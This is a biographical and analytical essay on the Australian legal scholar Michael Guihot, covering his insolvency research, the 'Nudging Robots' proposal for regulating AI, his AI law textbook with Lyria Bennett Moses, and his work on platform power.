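# Michael Guihot: from commercial lawyer to scholar of artificial intelligence regulation

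## Legal practice, insolvency research and the move to QUT

Michael Guihot is an Australian legal academic who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). He is an associate professor in the Faculty of Business and Law at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. On his QUT profile page, *Associate Professor Michael Guihot*, he says he is also interested in how AI affects legal work and in the power that technology companies have over the people who use their products. Readers outside Australia are most likely to come across his name on "Nudging Robots", a 2017 article on how governments might regulate AI, and law students may know him as co-author of a textbook on AI and robots. He came to the subject fairly late. Before 2016, he practised commercial law in Sydney for about a decade and then wrote about companies that collapse owing money in several countries.

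### Commercial practice in Sydney

Guihot earned his Bachelor of Laws at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales. From 1999 to 2006 he worked in Sydney for Middletons Lawyers, a national firm that is now part of K&L Gates, where he was a senior associate. He then became in-house counsel at a global alcohol manufacturer, working on competition law, intellectual property and compliance. In 2007 he started a small commercial law firm in Sydney, and he was its managing partner and head of its commercial practice until 2010.

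Nearly all of this comes from Guihot himself. A staff page from about 2017, QUT's *Dr Michael Guihot*, includes a note that he contributed the information, and he wrote an older version of QUT's *Associate Professor Michael Guihot* in the first person. Neither account names the alcohol company or the Sydney firm. They differ slightly in that only the staff page describes him as founding the firm as well as running it. Their dates agree, but this isn't independent confirmation because Guihot supplied both sets.

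He went back to university teaching in 2010. The public record does not show where he taught between then and 2015, or when Deakin University, in Victoria, awarded his PhD; the staff page shows only that he had the doctorate by about 2017. QUT's publication list includes two of his articles from these years. The first, a 2013 article with J. McGee and T. Connor, is about critical thinking and the public value of legal education. In the second, from 2014, he interpreted Part 3-5 of the Australian Consumer Law, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from unsafe goods. His main research, though, was on insolvency.

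### A company that fails in two countries

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts. In an ordinary domestic case, a liquidator collects and sells the company's assets and divides the money among its creditors in an order set by national law. Cross-border insolvency is the failure of a company with assets or creditors in more than one country, and the term also covers the law that decides which courts and rules apply. These cases are difficult because each country has its own courts and its own order of payment.

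A hypothetical furniture company with its head office in Sydney has A$6 million of property in Australia and A$4 million in England. It owes A$15 million to Australian creditors and A$5 million to English ones. Under universalism, one Sydney proceeding gathers all the assets and treats all the creditors alike, so A$10 million covers A$20 million of debt at 50 cents in the dollar. Under the rival approach, territorialism, each country applies its own law to the assets on its soil and pays the local creditors, so the Australians receive 40 cents in the dollar and the English receive 80.

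So the English creditors have every reason to hurry to an English court, and the Australians have every reason to stop them. Suppose the second round of lawyers, liquidators and hearings costs A$1 million. The creditors would then share A$9 million instead of A$10 million. The lost A$1 million is a transaction cost, meaning a cost of making, monitoring or enforcing an arrangement, as distinct from the price of what is exchanged.

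Guihot wrote about cross-border insolvency with Sandeep Gopalan, a law professor. In *Recognition and enforcement in cross-border insolvency law*, Gopalan and Guihot (2015) used Lehman Brothers to illustrate how messy real cases are. The American bank did business in over forty countries, through about 650 legal entities outside the United States. Gopalan and Guihot identified ten problems in cross-border cases. Some are legal, such as doubt over which country's rules apply or whether a lender's security over property will hold abroad. Others are practical, such as language, delay, and the higher interest that lenders charge when they cannot tell what they would recover. Small suppliers also cannot afford to appear in six courts at once, as a bank can, so the debtor and the richest creditors benefit most from the confusion.

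### What the Model Law does, and two things it leaves open

The main international response is the Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted on 30 May 1997. A model law, unlike a treaty, is a text that any country may enact as its own statute. Australia enacted this one in 2008.

In the furniture case, the Sydney liquidator would use the Model Law to ask an English court to recognise the Australian proceeding. The English court would look for the company's "centre of main interests". If that is in Australia, the Australian proceeding is the main one. If the company had only an establishment in Australia, the proceeding would be "non-main". Assets alone would not be enough for either. After recognising the proceeding, the English court can grant relief, such as letting the liquidator deal with the English property.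 Foreign creditors have the right to take part in local proceedings, and courts have a duty to cooperate "to the maximum extent possible". In *Judicial Cooperation in Cross-Border Insolvency*, Gleeson (2019), a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, remarked that such a duty might at first seem surprising, because a judge's basic task is to do justice according to law in the dispute at hand.

There is still no single worldwide order of payment. National laws differ and courts cooperate around them, a compromise known as modified universalism. Gopalan and Guihot reported that critics consider this compromise too uncertain, say it fails to reduce transaction costs, and think it has all the faults of territorialism. Gopalan and Guihot also criticised the slow adoption of the Model Law. Only twenty-two countries had adopted it before 10 September 2015, when seventeen African states did so together.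 The longer other countries take to adopt it, the more time courts in the early adopters have to interpret the same words differently.

Courts in different countries had already diverged on whether to enforce foreign insolvency judgments. Suppose the furniture company paid A$500,000 to a favoured supplier in London a few weeks before it failed. The Sydney liquidator sues to recover the money, the supplier does not appear, and the Sydney court orders repayment. The liquidator may be unable to enforce that order in England. In *Rubin v Eurofinance* (2012), the UK Supreme Court refused to enforce an American bankruptcy court's judgment of this kind against an English defendant who had not appeared in the American case. The Australian insolvency site Murrays Legal explained that the only remaining option was to bring a new claim under English law. American courts have been more willing to enforce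 foreign insolvency law.

The Model Law also deals with companies one at a time, but large businesses are usually groups of companies. If the furniture company had put its English property into an English subsidiary, that subsidiary would need its own proceeding, even if the same directors ran both. According to the University of Nottingham, the insolvency scholar Irit Mevorach examined 195 cases from eight jurisdictions and found that about half concerned groups.

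### The proposal for judges

Gopalan and Guihot's 2015 article is mainly about the first of these gaps, the enforcement of judgments. They examined Australian, American and British decisions to see whether courts were really practising modified universalism. These included *Ackers v Saad Investments* in Australia, litigation over the collapse of the childcare company ABC Learning Centres in the United States, and a line of British cases ending with *Rubin*. They also drew on theories from international relations about why states cooperate or refuse to. They concluded that the Model Law was insufficient and that universalism was the solution.

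Since no universal regime was in sight, Gopalan and Guihot looked to the courts. They argued that judges could use the express language of the Model Law to recognise and enforce foreign insolvency judgments, without waiting for an amendment. They expected this to lower costs, increase recoveries for creditors and make outcomes more predictable. The wording leaves room for this approach, because the Model Law allows a court to grant "any appropriate relief" once it has recognised a foreign proceeding.

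The proposal is attractive because it needs no new statute or diplomacy, but it depends on the same judges whose disagreement produced the gap. By 2015 the highest court in the United Kingdom had already chosen the narrow reading, which lower English courts have to follow. Outcomes are also hard to predict when each judge can decide whether to use the power. UNCITRAL chose the other remedy, which is to change the text. Murrays Legal reported from a working group session in Vienna in December 2016, where delegates were drafting one model law on insolvency judgments and another on company groups. European Union members wanted a narrow definition of an insolvency-related judgment, while the United States and other common law countries wanted a broad one.

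UNCITRAL adopted the model law on judgments in 2018 and later completed the one on groups. But a model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, so the slow adoption that Gopalan and Guihot had complained of started over. Gap-filling by judges would have been quicker, but judges were unwilling to do it. In 2022 the British government was still consulting on whether to bring the two texts into UK law. Even so, it expected to be "amongst the first countries to consider their implementation", according to its consultation paper, which the American Bankruptcy Institute reproduced.

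### Transaction costs and the doctorate

Guihot's thesis at Deakin examined how transaction costs affect the decisions involved in governing cross-border insolvency. He argued for the method in "Cross-border insolvency: A case for a transaction cost economics analysis", a long 2016 article in the *Norton Journal of Bankruptcy Law and Practice*.

Transaction cost economics compares different ways of organising the same dealing by what each costs to set up and police. For the furniture company, the comparison might start with territorialism, which costs the two governments almost nothing to arrange because each applies its own law, but leaves the creditors paying for two proceedings. Under universalism the creditors pay for only one, but Australia and England must first agree on common rules, check that each other's courts are following them, and decide what to do if they are not. The Model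 Law falls somewhere between the two. The comparison can also include private arrangements. Gopalan and Guihot described agreements in which the parties to parallel proceedings coordinate them by protocol, and a more ambitious scheme, proposed by other scholars, in which a company and its lenders would agree by contract, before any trouble, how to handle a future insolvency.

On this view, a state that refuses to join a universal scheme may be protecting its own creditors, but it may also have judged that the agreement would cost more than it saved. Guihot's QUT biography gives the question he asked in his thesis but not his answer, so it does not show whether he reached that conclusion.

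### The book with Gopalan

Gopalan, a former Rhodes Scholar at Oxford, was the new dean of Newcastle's law school in May 2013, according to the University of Newcastle's *New professor Sandeep Gopalan talks* (2013). He later moved to Deakin, according to his biography for a 2016 ICGL conference in Beijing. His book with Guihot, *Cross-Border Insolvency Law* (2015), went on sale in October 2015, though QUT's publication list dates it to 2016.

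The book has seven chapters. The first two cover theory and which court has jurisdiction, and the next two cover the common law, comity (the respect one country's courts show to another country's acts) and the Model Law as Australian courts apply it. The fifth is on company groups and the sixth on recognition and enforcement, the two areas in which the Model Law falls short. The last compares policy in the United States and the European Union. For the chapter on groups, Gopalan and Guihot examined the failures of Lehman Brothers and of Nortel Networks, a Canadian telecommunications company. They argued that without a global law for groups, each member company needs separate proceedings, and that the resulting uncertainty creates transaction costs. Murrays Legal quoted that passage when explaining why UNCITRAL was drafting a law on groups.

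LexisNexis, the publisher, aimed the book at insolvency practitioners, at lawyers who draft large deals and need to know what happens if one goes wrong, and at academics and students. A reviewer in 2017 thought it essential for practitioners and scholars of insolvency and comparative law, and liked that it covered other common law countries and the underlying theory as well as Australian law.

### First years at QUT

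Guihot joined QUT in 2015 as a senior lecturer. His teaching there closely followed his career in practice. He taught Commercial Remedies, a unit on what a court can order when someone breaks a contract, commits a civil wrong or breaches a duty in equity, and Commercial and Personal Property Law, which deals with property other than land. He also taught competition law to undergraduates and postgraduates, and insolvency to postgraduates. He lists torts and civil procedure among the other subjects he has taught. In 2016 he became a Fellow of the United Kingdom's Higher Education Academy, a professional recognition for university teachers.

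Guihot was still researching insolvency when he began working on AI. On the same page, in about 2017, he gave cross-border insolvency as his field of research, and he had recently won a grant to extend his doctoral work to the United Kingdom and Europe. By then he had also shared in a 2016 seed grant to review AI regulation and was preparing a new subject on AI, robots and the law.

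## The 2016 grant and the "Nudging Robots" proposal

Guihot's work on AI began with the 2016 seed grant, which he shared with a team of researchers. Their review led to the paper *Nudging Robots* (2017), which Guihot wrote with Anne Matthew and Nicolas Suzor, his colleagues in QUT's law faculty. According to his QUT staff page, he presented the paper at the We Robot conference at Yale Law School in April 2017.

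We Robot is an annual meeting on robot law and policy, founded in 2012 by Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami. In 2017 it ran on 31 March and 1 April. In *Have robot, will legislate*, Grossman (2017) thought the discussions reflected public anxiety about AI more than they had in earlier years. Proposals for rules were appearing quickly. Scientists meeting at Asilomar in California had released 23 principles, and a group from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford had called for a regulator to make sure algorithms were fair. One question Grossman took from the conference was how a government can regulate a company that operates on a larger scale than the government does. The three QUT authors were working on much the same problem.

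They dated their 60-page preprint 28 July 2017 and posted it on 11 August. The final article came out in volume 20, issue 2 of the Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment & Technology Law (2017). Vanderbilt's online repository files that issue under 2020, and some citations use that year, but the issue's own heading is "Winter 2017".

### Why AI was "relatively unregulated"

In their abstract, Guihot and colleagues argue that existing AI applications already cause enough harm to justify some regulation, whether or not people are right to fear that AI will one day threaten humanity's existence. They worry that governments' ability to regulate has not kept up with the technology.

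The first reason they give is that regulation has become decentred. In the traditional picture, a government makes a rule, checks whether companies obey it and punishes those that don't. Under decentred regulation, governments share that work with companies, industry bodies and others. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays, for example, may have to satisfy a health department, but it may also depend on the software company's own testing policy, a technical standard from an engineering body and guidance from the radiologists' professional college. Each of these organisations controls part of what happens, and the government may not be the most important.

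Clarke (2019), an Australian consultant and researcher, described the same change with more suspicion in *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*. Regulatory scholars used to recommend an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator educates and encourages companies at the wide base, and can move up to mediation and arbitration, then to orders and restrictions, and at the top to suspending or cancelling a company's right to operate. Clarke thought governments in many countries had withdrawn from this kind of formal regulation, partly because the companies were strong enough to resist it.

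Guihot, Matthew and Suzor also point out that governments had fewer resources and technology companies had grown stronger. These trends make each other worse, because a regulator that cannot pay for specialists has to ask the company how its system works, and the company can decide how much to tell. Together with decentring, these trends had left AI development "relatively unregulated". Guihot later studied company power as a subject in its own right.

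The word "relatively" is needed because existing laws already applied to AI. Clarke listed contract, consumer protection, product liability, negligence, anti-discrimination and data protection law among them. But nobody could be sure how a court would apply these laws to a new kind of machine, and people who were harmed might find the courts slow, expensive or useless. Laws written specifically for AI were rare. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found little in the United States beyond a few states' laws on driverless vehicles and drones. South Korea had passed a law on intelligent robots in 2008, but Clarke judged that it did almost nothing except promote the industry.

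Companies and industry bodies filled the gap with soft law, meaning codes of practice, standards and principles that guide conduct but that no court enforces directly. Engineers can revise a standard without waiting for a parliament, which helps when a technology changes quickly. The people who write the standards usually understand the product, but they usually also have a stake in it. A company that helps write its own code can leave out the rules that would cost it most, and a customer harmed as a result has no claim under the code. Guihot and colleagues argued that public regulators should stop leaving AI regulation to soft law, but they did not propose abolishing it.

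### The two steps

Their proposal concerns ex ante regulation, which acts before harm occurs, rather than liability imposed afterwards. It has two steps. First, governments set expectations and send signals to influence the people and companies developing AI. The authors call this nudging. Second, public regulators take part in the relevant industries, learn how they work and begin to assess the risks. They can then regulate the most dangerous areas first.

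The order follows from the regulator's shortage of resources. A government can send a signal with little money and before it knows much about the technology. Detailed rules are expensive to write and enforce, and a bad one may prohibit something harmless while missing the real danger. The regulator therefore uses its small budget to learn about the technology before writing rules.

Suppose a regulator with a handful of staff is responsible for three kinds of aged-care robot: 5,000 that talk to residents, 1,000 that dispense medicine and 200 that lift people out of bed. The regulator knows the sales figures and little else. The example and all its numbers are invented.

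It first announces that it expects every manufacturer to record injuries and near misses, let staff stop the machine by hand, and not send recordings from a resident's room to anyone outside the home. It doesn't order anything or threaten fines. Some manufacturers change their designs because nursing homes start asking about the announcement, and others because they think the government will eventually make the expectations compulsory.

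In the second step, the regulator's staff join the committee drafting a technical standard, visit test laboratories and ask nursing homes for their records. They learn that each lifting robot has about a 1 in 100 chance of seriously injuring someone in a year, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a medicine dispenser. With 200 lifting robots and 1,000 dispensers in use, that comes to two serious injuries a year from the lifting robots and one every two years from the dispensers. The talking robots injure nobody. The regulator therefore writes its first binding rule for the lifting robots, whereas it would have started with the more numerous talking robots if it had looked only at sales.

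The example also shows that the method is harder to apply when harms differ in kind. The talking robots may record thousands of private conversations. Taeihagh (2021), in *Governance of artificial intelligence*, cited Guihot, Matthew and Suzor, among others, on the danger that personal care robots and networked medical devices could gather information for surveillance. No simple calculation shows how many recorded conversations are as bad as a broken hip, so a regulator has to decide which kinds of harm count, and how much, before it can rank them.

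Guihot and colleagues offered a set of risk classes drawn from the existing literature. In the abstract, they call it an "initial classification" and do not list the classes. They meant it as a starting point for regulators, to direct further research into different uses of AI. They also thought that regulators needed to know the industry well before they could classify its risks properly, which is why the second step begins with taking part.

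British policymakers had already taken up sorting by risk in the 1990s, also because regulators had more problems than time or money. The European Union has since built its AI Act around four tiers of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) points out that a robot that comforts a grieving child and a program that recommends videos can both fall into the "limited" tier, though a child may become attached to the robot in a way that nobody becomes attached to a list of videos. Any short list of classes will group some unlike things together. The 2017 proposal has some protection against this, since a regulator that keeps working with an industry can notice the mistake and move the robot to another class more quickly than a legislature that has fixed the tiers in a statute.

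### Is it really a nudge?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in 2008. A nudge is a feature of the way a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or changing the financial incentives much. In a familiar example, far more people save in a workplace pension if the employer enrols everyone and lets them leave than if they have to fill in a form to join, even though the options and the money are the same.

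Guihot, Matthew and Suzor use "nudge" more loosely, to mean governments setting expectations and sending signals to influence AI developers. The pension nudge works because busy people tend to leave a form alone, but a large company with lawyers and a budget is less likely to adopt a safety practice out of inertia. It may well adopt one because it thinks a law is coming, but then the signal has worked by changing what the company expects to pay. On Thaler and Sunstein's definition, that is closer to an incentive or an implied threat.

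The proposal may still be right, but studies showing that default settings change how employees save provide very little evidence about whether a minister's speech will change how a technology company tests its products.

A later academic case for nudging new technologies stays closer to the term's original meaning. In *Using Nudges to Regulate New Technologies*, Cohen summarised an argument he had made with the legal researcher Hadar Jabotinsky. Like the QUT authors, they start from the premise that regulators know less than the industry. They argue that when uncertainty is extremely high, a nudge is better than a binding rule because people can ignore it if the regulator has guessed wrong. Their tools include disclosure, default contracts, prominent warnings and social pressure. The American securities regulator, for instance, advertised a fake cryptocurrency called HoweyCoin. Anyone who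 tried to invest landed on a page explaining how to recognise a fraud.

In one of their examples, a regulator announces at an important conference that a certain technology is dangerous, which is almost exactly the first step of the 2017 proposal. Other examples are more coercive than they seem. Cohen suggests forcing makers of electric bicycles to print a picture of an injured rider on the box, to encourage buyers to wear helmets. Buyers can ignore the picture, but the manufacturer has to print it, and somebody has to enforce that requirement. The QUT authors wanted to influence the companies themselves, using signals not backed by any such requirement.

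### Scherer's alternative

A year before *Nudging Robots*, Scherer, an American attorney, published a very different plan in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. He assigned each job to the part of government he thought best suited to it. Legislatures would set the principles because they have democratic legitimacy, and a specialist agency would write the detailed rules because it can employ experts. Courts would continue to decide who pays after an accident, as they are used to doing.

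His plan centres on a new agency that would certify AI systems. Manufacturers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those responsible for uncertified systems would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm however careful they had been. If an uncertified lifting robot dropped a resident and caused A$100,000 of harm, the manufacturer would still be liable even if it proved that it had tested the robot thoroughly.

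Scherer called this an "indirect" form of regulation. Like a nudge, his plan leaves companies free to choose. They could still sell uncertified systems, but doing so would cost them more. That gives a company a reason to cooperate even if it doesn't care what the government thinks of it, which the first step of the QUT proposal can't guarantee.

Scherer's plan needs a statute, an agency, and enough experts to examine complicated systems. Guihot and colleagues began from the view that governments were short of these resources. The plan also needs a legal definition of AI, because an agency that grants or refuses certificates has to know which products it covers. Scherer admitted that no definition was widely accepted, and noted that the leading textbook presented eight. A government doesn't need such a definition to send a signal about care robots.

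Scherer knew that regulating AI in advance would be difficult. Developers need little physical infrastructure, so they can work without attracting attention. They may be scattered across several countries. They may also combine components that other people designed for other purposes, and outsiders may be unable to see a dangerous feature in the finished system. The second step of the QUT proposal helps with this last problem, because a regulator that works closely with an industry is more likely to understand its products. It does much less about a developer who belongs to no industry body and attends no meetings. Strict liability would reach that developer after an accident, but only if the victim could identify the developer and there was money to collect. Scherer recognised that liability might be useless after a catastrophe.

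Guihot, Matthew and Suzor also draw a different conclusion from Scherer about the size of technology companies. They see the companies' growing power as one reason governments lost control, while Scherer thought the large role of corporations in AI made effective regulation more feasible. Both points are sound. A regulator can find a large company more easily than a hundred scattered programmers, and can sue it for more money, but the company can also afford to fight the regulator for years. Scherer's plan makes better use of the fact that large companies are easy to find and sue, because liability is most effective against a defendant that can pay, but the QUT proposal is more realistic about their ability to fight back.

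### Whether signals can move powerful companies

The obvious objection to *Nudging Robots* is that a company powerful enough to escape regulation can also ignore a nudge. Clarke did not discuss the article, but his argument applies to it. He thought it very unlikely that all organisations would act responsibly by choice. The existing codes for AI covered only a fraction of what was needed, and nobody could enforce them. He also warned that some regulatory measures exist mainly to look like action and so prevent stronger ones. He proposed co-regulation, in which parliament sets the requirements, the penalties and the regulators' powers, and an independent body representing everyone affected works out the detailed obligations. Industry would still take part, but under a statute from the start.

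Guihot and colleagues partly answer this with their second step. They do not expect signals to be enough on their own, so the regulator uses signals first, while it is learning, and then regulates the worst risks. On this reading, the proposal resembles the enforcement pyramid, with a regulator that starts at the bottom because it is not yet able to move up.

The signal works only if the threat of later regulation is credible. A manufacturer might be able to meet the government's expectations now for A$2 million, or wait and spend A$6 million recalling and redesigning its robots if those expectations become compulsory. If it puts the chance of a binding rule at one in five, its expected loss from waiting is A$1.2 million, so it waits. If it puts the chance at one in two, the expected loss is A$3 million, so it complies. A lack of money and staff makes signals attractive to a government, but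 it also weakens them, because a company that knows about it has good reason to doubt that the government will act.

Companies sometimes respond for other reasons. A hospital may refuse to buy a product that the health department has criticised, and insurers and investors also read the department's announcements. Clarke counted this pressure among the "natural controls" on a technology but did not think it was enough for AI. Such pressure probably works best where buyers are few and well informed, as hospitals are, and worst where millions of people use a free service they have no practical way to judge.

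Regulators who take part in an industry, relying on companies for information and meeting the same people every month, may come to see the problems as the companies do. They may also lack the legal power to act on what they learn, for example by taking a dangerous robot off the market. The two-step process is therefore most convincing as a way for regulators to decide where to use powers they already have, or that a parliament is willing to give them. Otherwise, Clarke's sequence, which starts with a statute, looks safer.

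Governments have since tried both routes. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the newsletter article *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. California compels companies to hand over some of the knowledge that Guihot, Matthew and Suzor hoped regulators would gather by taking part. Australia has stayed closer to their proposal. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the federal government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a general AI statute, and announced an AI Safety Institute to study the risks and advise regulators. The institute can do much of the learning that the second step calls for, but regulators will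 have to impose any penalties under existing laws.

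## Teaching AI law and the 2020 textbook

Guihot planned to begin teaching a new subject on AI in 2018. On his older QUT staff page he tentatively titled it Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Law, and he kept that title. In a later QUT profile, written while his textbook of the same name was forthcoming, he said he was teaching it as a "new unit". It was therefore running by about 2020, though he did not say whether it had started in 2018.

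QUT now uses the unit to promote its law degree. A graduate in the QUT prospectus named it and a unit on privacy and data ethics as good preparation for legal work today. The university also offers a minor in law, technology and innovation, in which students learn how lawyers use generative AI and the legal, ethical and social problems it raises.

Guihot uses generative AI in his teaching. According to his newer QUT profile, his students try the tools to find out what they do well and badly, then discuss the legal and ethical consequences. He wants them to leave with "informed skepticism". In 2025 the university named him its David Gardiner Teacher of the Year. QUT said he had measurably improved students' engagement and critical thinking and widened his colleagues' use of technology, but it gave no figures.

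### Academic roles and promotion

Before the textbook came out, Guihot also ran a monthly reading group in the law school on technology, regulation and society, which worked through the classic writings on technology law. At the time, he was also deputy chair of the Society on Social Implications of Technology (Australia). He mentions neither role in his newer profile, so he may have given them up.

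Guihot became an associate professor some time between the book's publication and the 2025 award. QUT still called him a senior lecturer when it announced the book, *Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Law*. One profile seems to contradict this by calling him an associate professor while describing the book as forthcoming, but QUT most likely updated his title without revising the text below it. QUT has also reorganised since he joined its Faculty of Law, and he now works in a Faculty of Business and Law.

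He also helps lead a program on public health and technology law at the Australian Centre for Health Law Research, according to QUT's *2025 David Gardiner Teacher of the Year*.

Guihot offers to supervise research students on two topics. The first is the relationship between technological and legal change. QUT asks candidates to choose one emerging technology, such as blockchain, gene editing or commercial spaceflight, and use it to test a familiar theory or truism about law and technology. The second topic, described in QUT's *lawtech regtech and the automated future*, covers software for legal practice ("lawtech") and public regulation ("regtech"). These are invitations to apply and do not show how many students he has supervised or what they found.

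The second topic follows from work he had already published. In 2019 the *North Carolina Journal of Law and Technology* published his long article on new technology and the end of the large law firms' monopoly. QUT also lists a submission on AI governance and leadership that he and M. Rimmer made that year to the Australian Human Rights Commission and the World Economic Forum.

### The book with Bennett Moses

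Guihot wrote the textbook with Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW Sydney who had written about law and technological change for many years. *Artificial intelligence, robots and the law* (Guihot and Bennett Moses, 2020) has eleven chapters and 235 pages. The Queensland Supreme Court library dates the book to 2020, while a later review gives 30 March 2021 as the publication date.

The first three chapters explain the technology, the ethical principles proposed for it, and theories of how to regulate it. The fourth covers the main branches of ordinary law: tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), contract, crime and personal property. The next five deal with automated decisions, privacy, liability and insurance, competition and consumer law, and the future of work. Chapter 10 covers rules for particular technologies, including bots and autonomous weapons. Guihot had taught or published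 on several of these subjects before he took up AI.

Guihot and Bennett Moses spend some time on definitions because they want lawyers, engineers and regulators to use terms the same way. Sellers can also profit from confusion about what counts as AI. Korpela (2021) noted in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Law* that some advertise products as AI when they are not, which misleads regulators as well as customers.

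Nicholas Korpela, who was affiliated with QUT, reviewed the book in *Law, Technology and Humans*, a journal published by the university, so he was not a wholly independent judge of a colleague's work. He called it a comprehensive introduction and recommended it to students, practising lawyers and the general public. But he warned that readers who wanted the finer debates would need to read journal articles, and he thought a book written for law students should have included case studies or practice questions.

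Darren Grayson Chng reached much the same view in a 2022 review for the Society for Computers and Law. He found the language simple enough for students and non-lawyers, and thought most of the book would be useful outside Australia. But he thought it did not go deeply into any topic, and advised specialists to borrow a copy before deciding whether to buy one. He thought the nine middle chapters read like separate papers, and suggested putting the theory in chapter 3 after the examples in chapter 10.

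The book's length makes their shared criticism believable. Its eleven chapters fill 235 pages, an average of about 21 pages each, and chapter 4 has to cover four branches of law in roughly that space. That may be about right for a student new to the field, but a lawyer whose client has lost money to a faulty algorithm would need much more.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that law changes more slowly than technology and so leaves gaps. A company can release a new product within months, while a parliament may need years to hold an inquiry, draft a bill and pass it. The strongest version of the claim is that no law applies to the product in the meantime.

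Guihot and Bennett Moses reject that version. As Chng reported, they reply that people who complain about the pacing problem overlook that technologies rarely operate without any regulation. Bennett Moses had taken this view long before the textbook. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she objected that people who say the law cannot "keep up" seldom explain what keeping up would mean. She argued that most new technology creates no need for the law to catch up. Killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder, and the ordinary rules still apply to the latest model of Holden, an Australian make of car.

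A harder case would be a Brisbane supermarket that delivers groceries with a small robot that drives itself along the footpath. In this invented example, no parliament has passed a law about delivery robots, and the robot knocks over a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. If the supermarket sent the robot out knowing its sensor was faulty, she could sue for negligence. She might also have a claim against the manufacturer under Part 3-5 of the Australian Consumer Law, the subject of Guihot's 2014 article. That claim would not require her to have bought the robot or to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If someone had deliberately steered the robot into her, that person would have committed a crime, just as if they had used a bicycle.

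Existing law therefore applies to the accident, but some of the answers are uncertain. Under Part 3-5, a manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods. Suppose it sold the supermarket a safe robot in March and sent out a faulty software update in June. The manufacturer would argue that the robot was safe when supplied, and the pedestrian would argue that the update was itself a supply of defective goods. The outcome will remain uncertain until a court or parliament settles the point.

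Chng pointed out that an industry's regulator can often amend its own rules, or take a softer approach, while the government works out a proper response. In Brisbane, for example, the road authority might let the robots operate only at walking pace and only in certain suburbs.

This is a good answer to the claim that new technology arrives with no law to govern it, but a weaker answer to the complaint about delay. Getting a court to decide what "supply" means could easily cost the pedestrian more than she would recover in damages for a broken wrist. She would probably settle, and the next person injured by a robot would face the same uncertainty.

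The textbook is mainly about the law that regulators would enforce, so it need not conflict with the description of AI development as "relatively unregulated" in *Nudging Robots*, a 2017 article mainly about regulators' lack of money and expertise.

### When existing law is not enough

According to Korpela, Guihot and Bennett Moses would first use existing law to protect people's rights and balance competing interests, and would reform it where it can no longer do so. If a court accepted the manufacturer's defence, and the supermarket had taken reasonable care, the pedestrian would have nobody to sue for the broken wrist. On their approach, that would be a reason to change the law.

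Parliament would then have to choose between a general reform and a specific one. It could make manufacturers responsible for defects in later updates to any product, which would also protect someone whose oven overheated after an update. Or it could pass a rule for delivery robots alone, which might deal better with questions that arise only on footpaths, such as speed and who must give way, but would not protect the oven's owner. Guihot and Bennett Moses consider both kinds of reform.

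They also argue that lawmakers need not wait for each invention and then react to it. Korpela took this to mean that a parliament can write a law broadly enough to cover later versions of a technology. Bennett Moses had explained in 2007 that this approach has limits. Lawyers often recommend "technology-neutral" drafting, in which a statute describes the conduct it covers without naming any device. She argued that such drafting might deal properly with existing technologies but does not work when technology keeps changing. She thought the legal system should keep treating different technologies fairly as they develop, and that this takes suitable institutions as well as careful wording.

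The software update shows why. Part 3-5 does not name particular machines, so it covers robots without amendment. But its defence depends on the moment of supply, which made more sense when products stayed the same after leaving the factory. Better drafting would have helped only if the drafters had foreseen products that change after sale. Otherwise, somebody has to notice the problem later and have the authority to get it fixed. Guihot and Bennett Moses seem to accept this for the laws on big data and surveillance, which Korpela reported need constant monitoring to check that they are still fit for purpose.

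### Rights before ethical principles

The textbook has a chapter on ethical principles for AI, but its authors put more trust in law. They observe that enthusiasm for innovation can make people reluctant to restrict a new technology, or even to think about how others might misuse it. According to Korpela, they regard ethical rules as important but think the main aim should still be enforcing rights and having regulation that suits its purpose. Guihot had taken much the same view of soft law in 2017.

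The difference matters most to someone who has suffered harm. A bank may publish a principle that its lending software will treat everyone fairly. If the software rejects a woman because of her sex, she cannot sue the bank for breaking that principle, but she can complain under anti-discrimination law. She would still have to find out why the software rejected her, which may be difficult if the bank does not know either.

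Ethical principles can still have some legal effect. Australian consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading their customers, so a bank that advertised its fairness but never tested its software might be in breach. A parliament can also turn a principle into a binding duty. Guihot and Bennett Moses discuss how ethical principles become legal rules, but Chng was disappointed that they gave the subject only two paragraphs. The complaint is fair, because they prefer enforceable rights and readers who agree will want to know how to turn principles into such rights.

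### Data as property

Australian law does not treat data as property. In their chapter on privacy, Guihot and Bennett Moses take the view that this does not fit easily with the way people often speak of "my data" as if they owned it.

The law of personal property developed around things like the delivery robot, which one person can hold and keep from others. If a thief takes the robot, the supermarket no longer has it and can demand it back. But if someone copies the robot's video of the accident, the supermarket still has the video. A business can protect information in other ways, such as contract, a duty of confidence or sometimes copyright, but each has its own conditions and none amounts to owning the data itself.

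Appearing in the video does not make the pedestrian its owner either. Privacy law may entitle her to ask the supermarket for access to personal information it holds about her, and it restricts what the supermarket may do with that information, but she cannot sell the video or demand rent for it. Owning it might not protect her any better, because an owner can sign property away, and many people would probably do so by clicking "agree" on terms they had not read. The companies that write those terms claim their own property rights in the software and systems they use to collect the data.

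## Platform power and the law of property

In *Power and Personal Property Law in the Age of Informational Capitalism* (2022), an article in the *Arizona Law Journal of Emerging Technologies*, Guihot argues that large technology companies have gained power over their users by keeping ownership of nearly everything the users depend on. He argues that ordinary contract and property law allowed them to do this.

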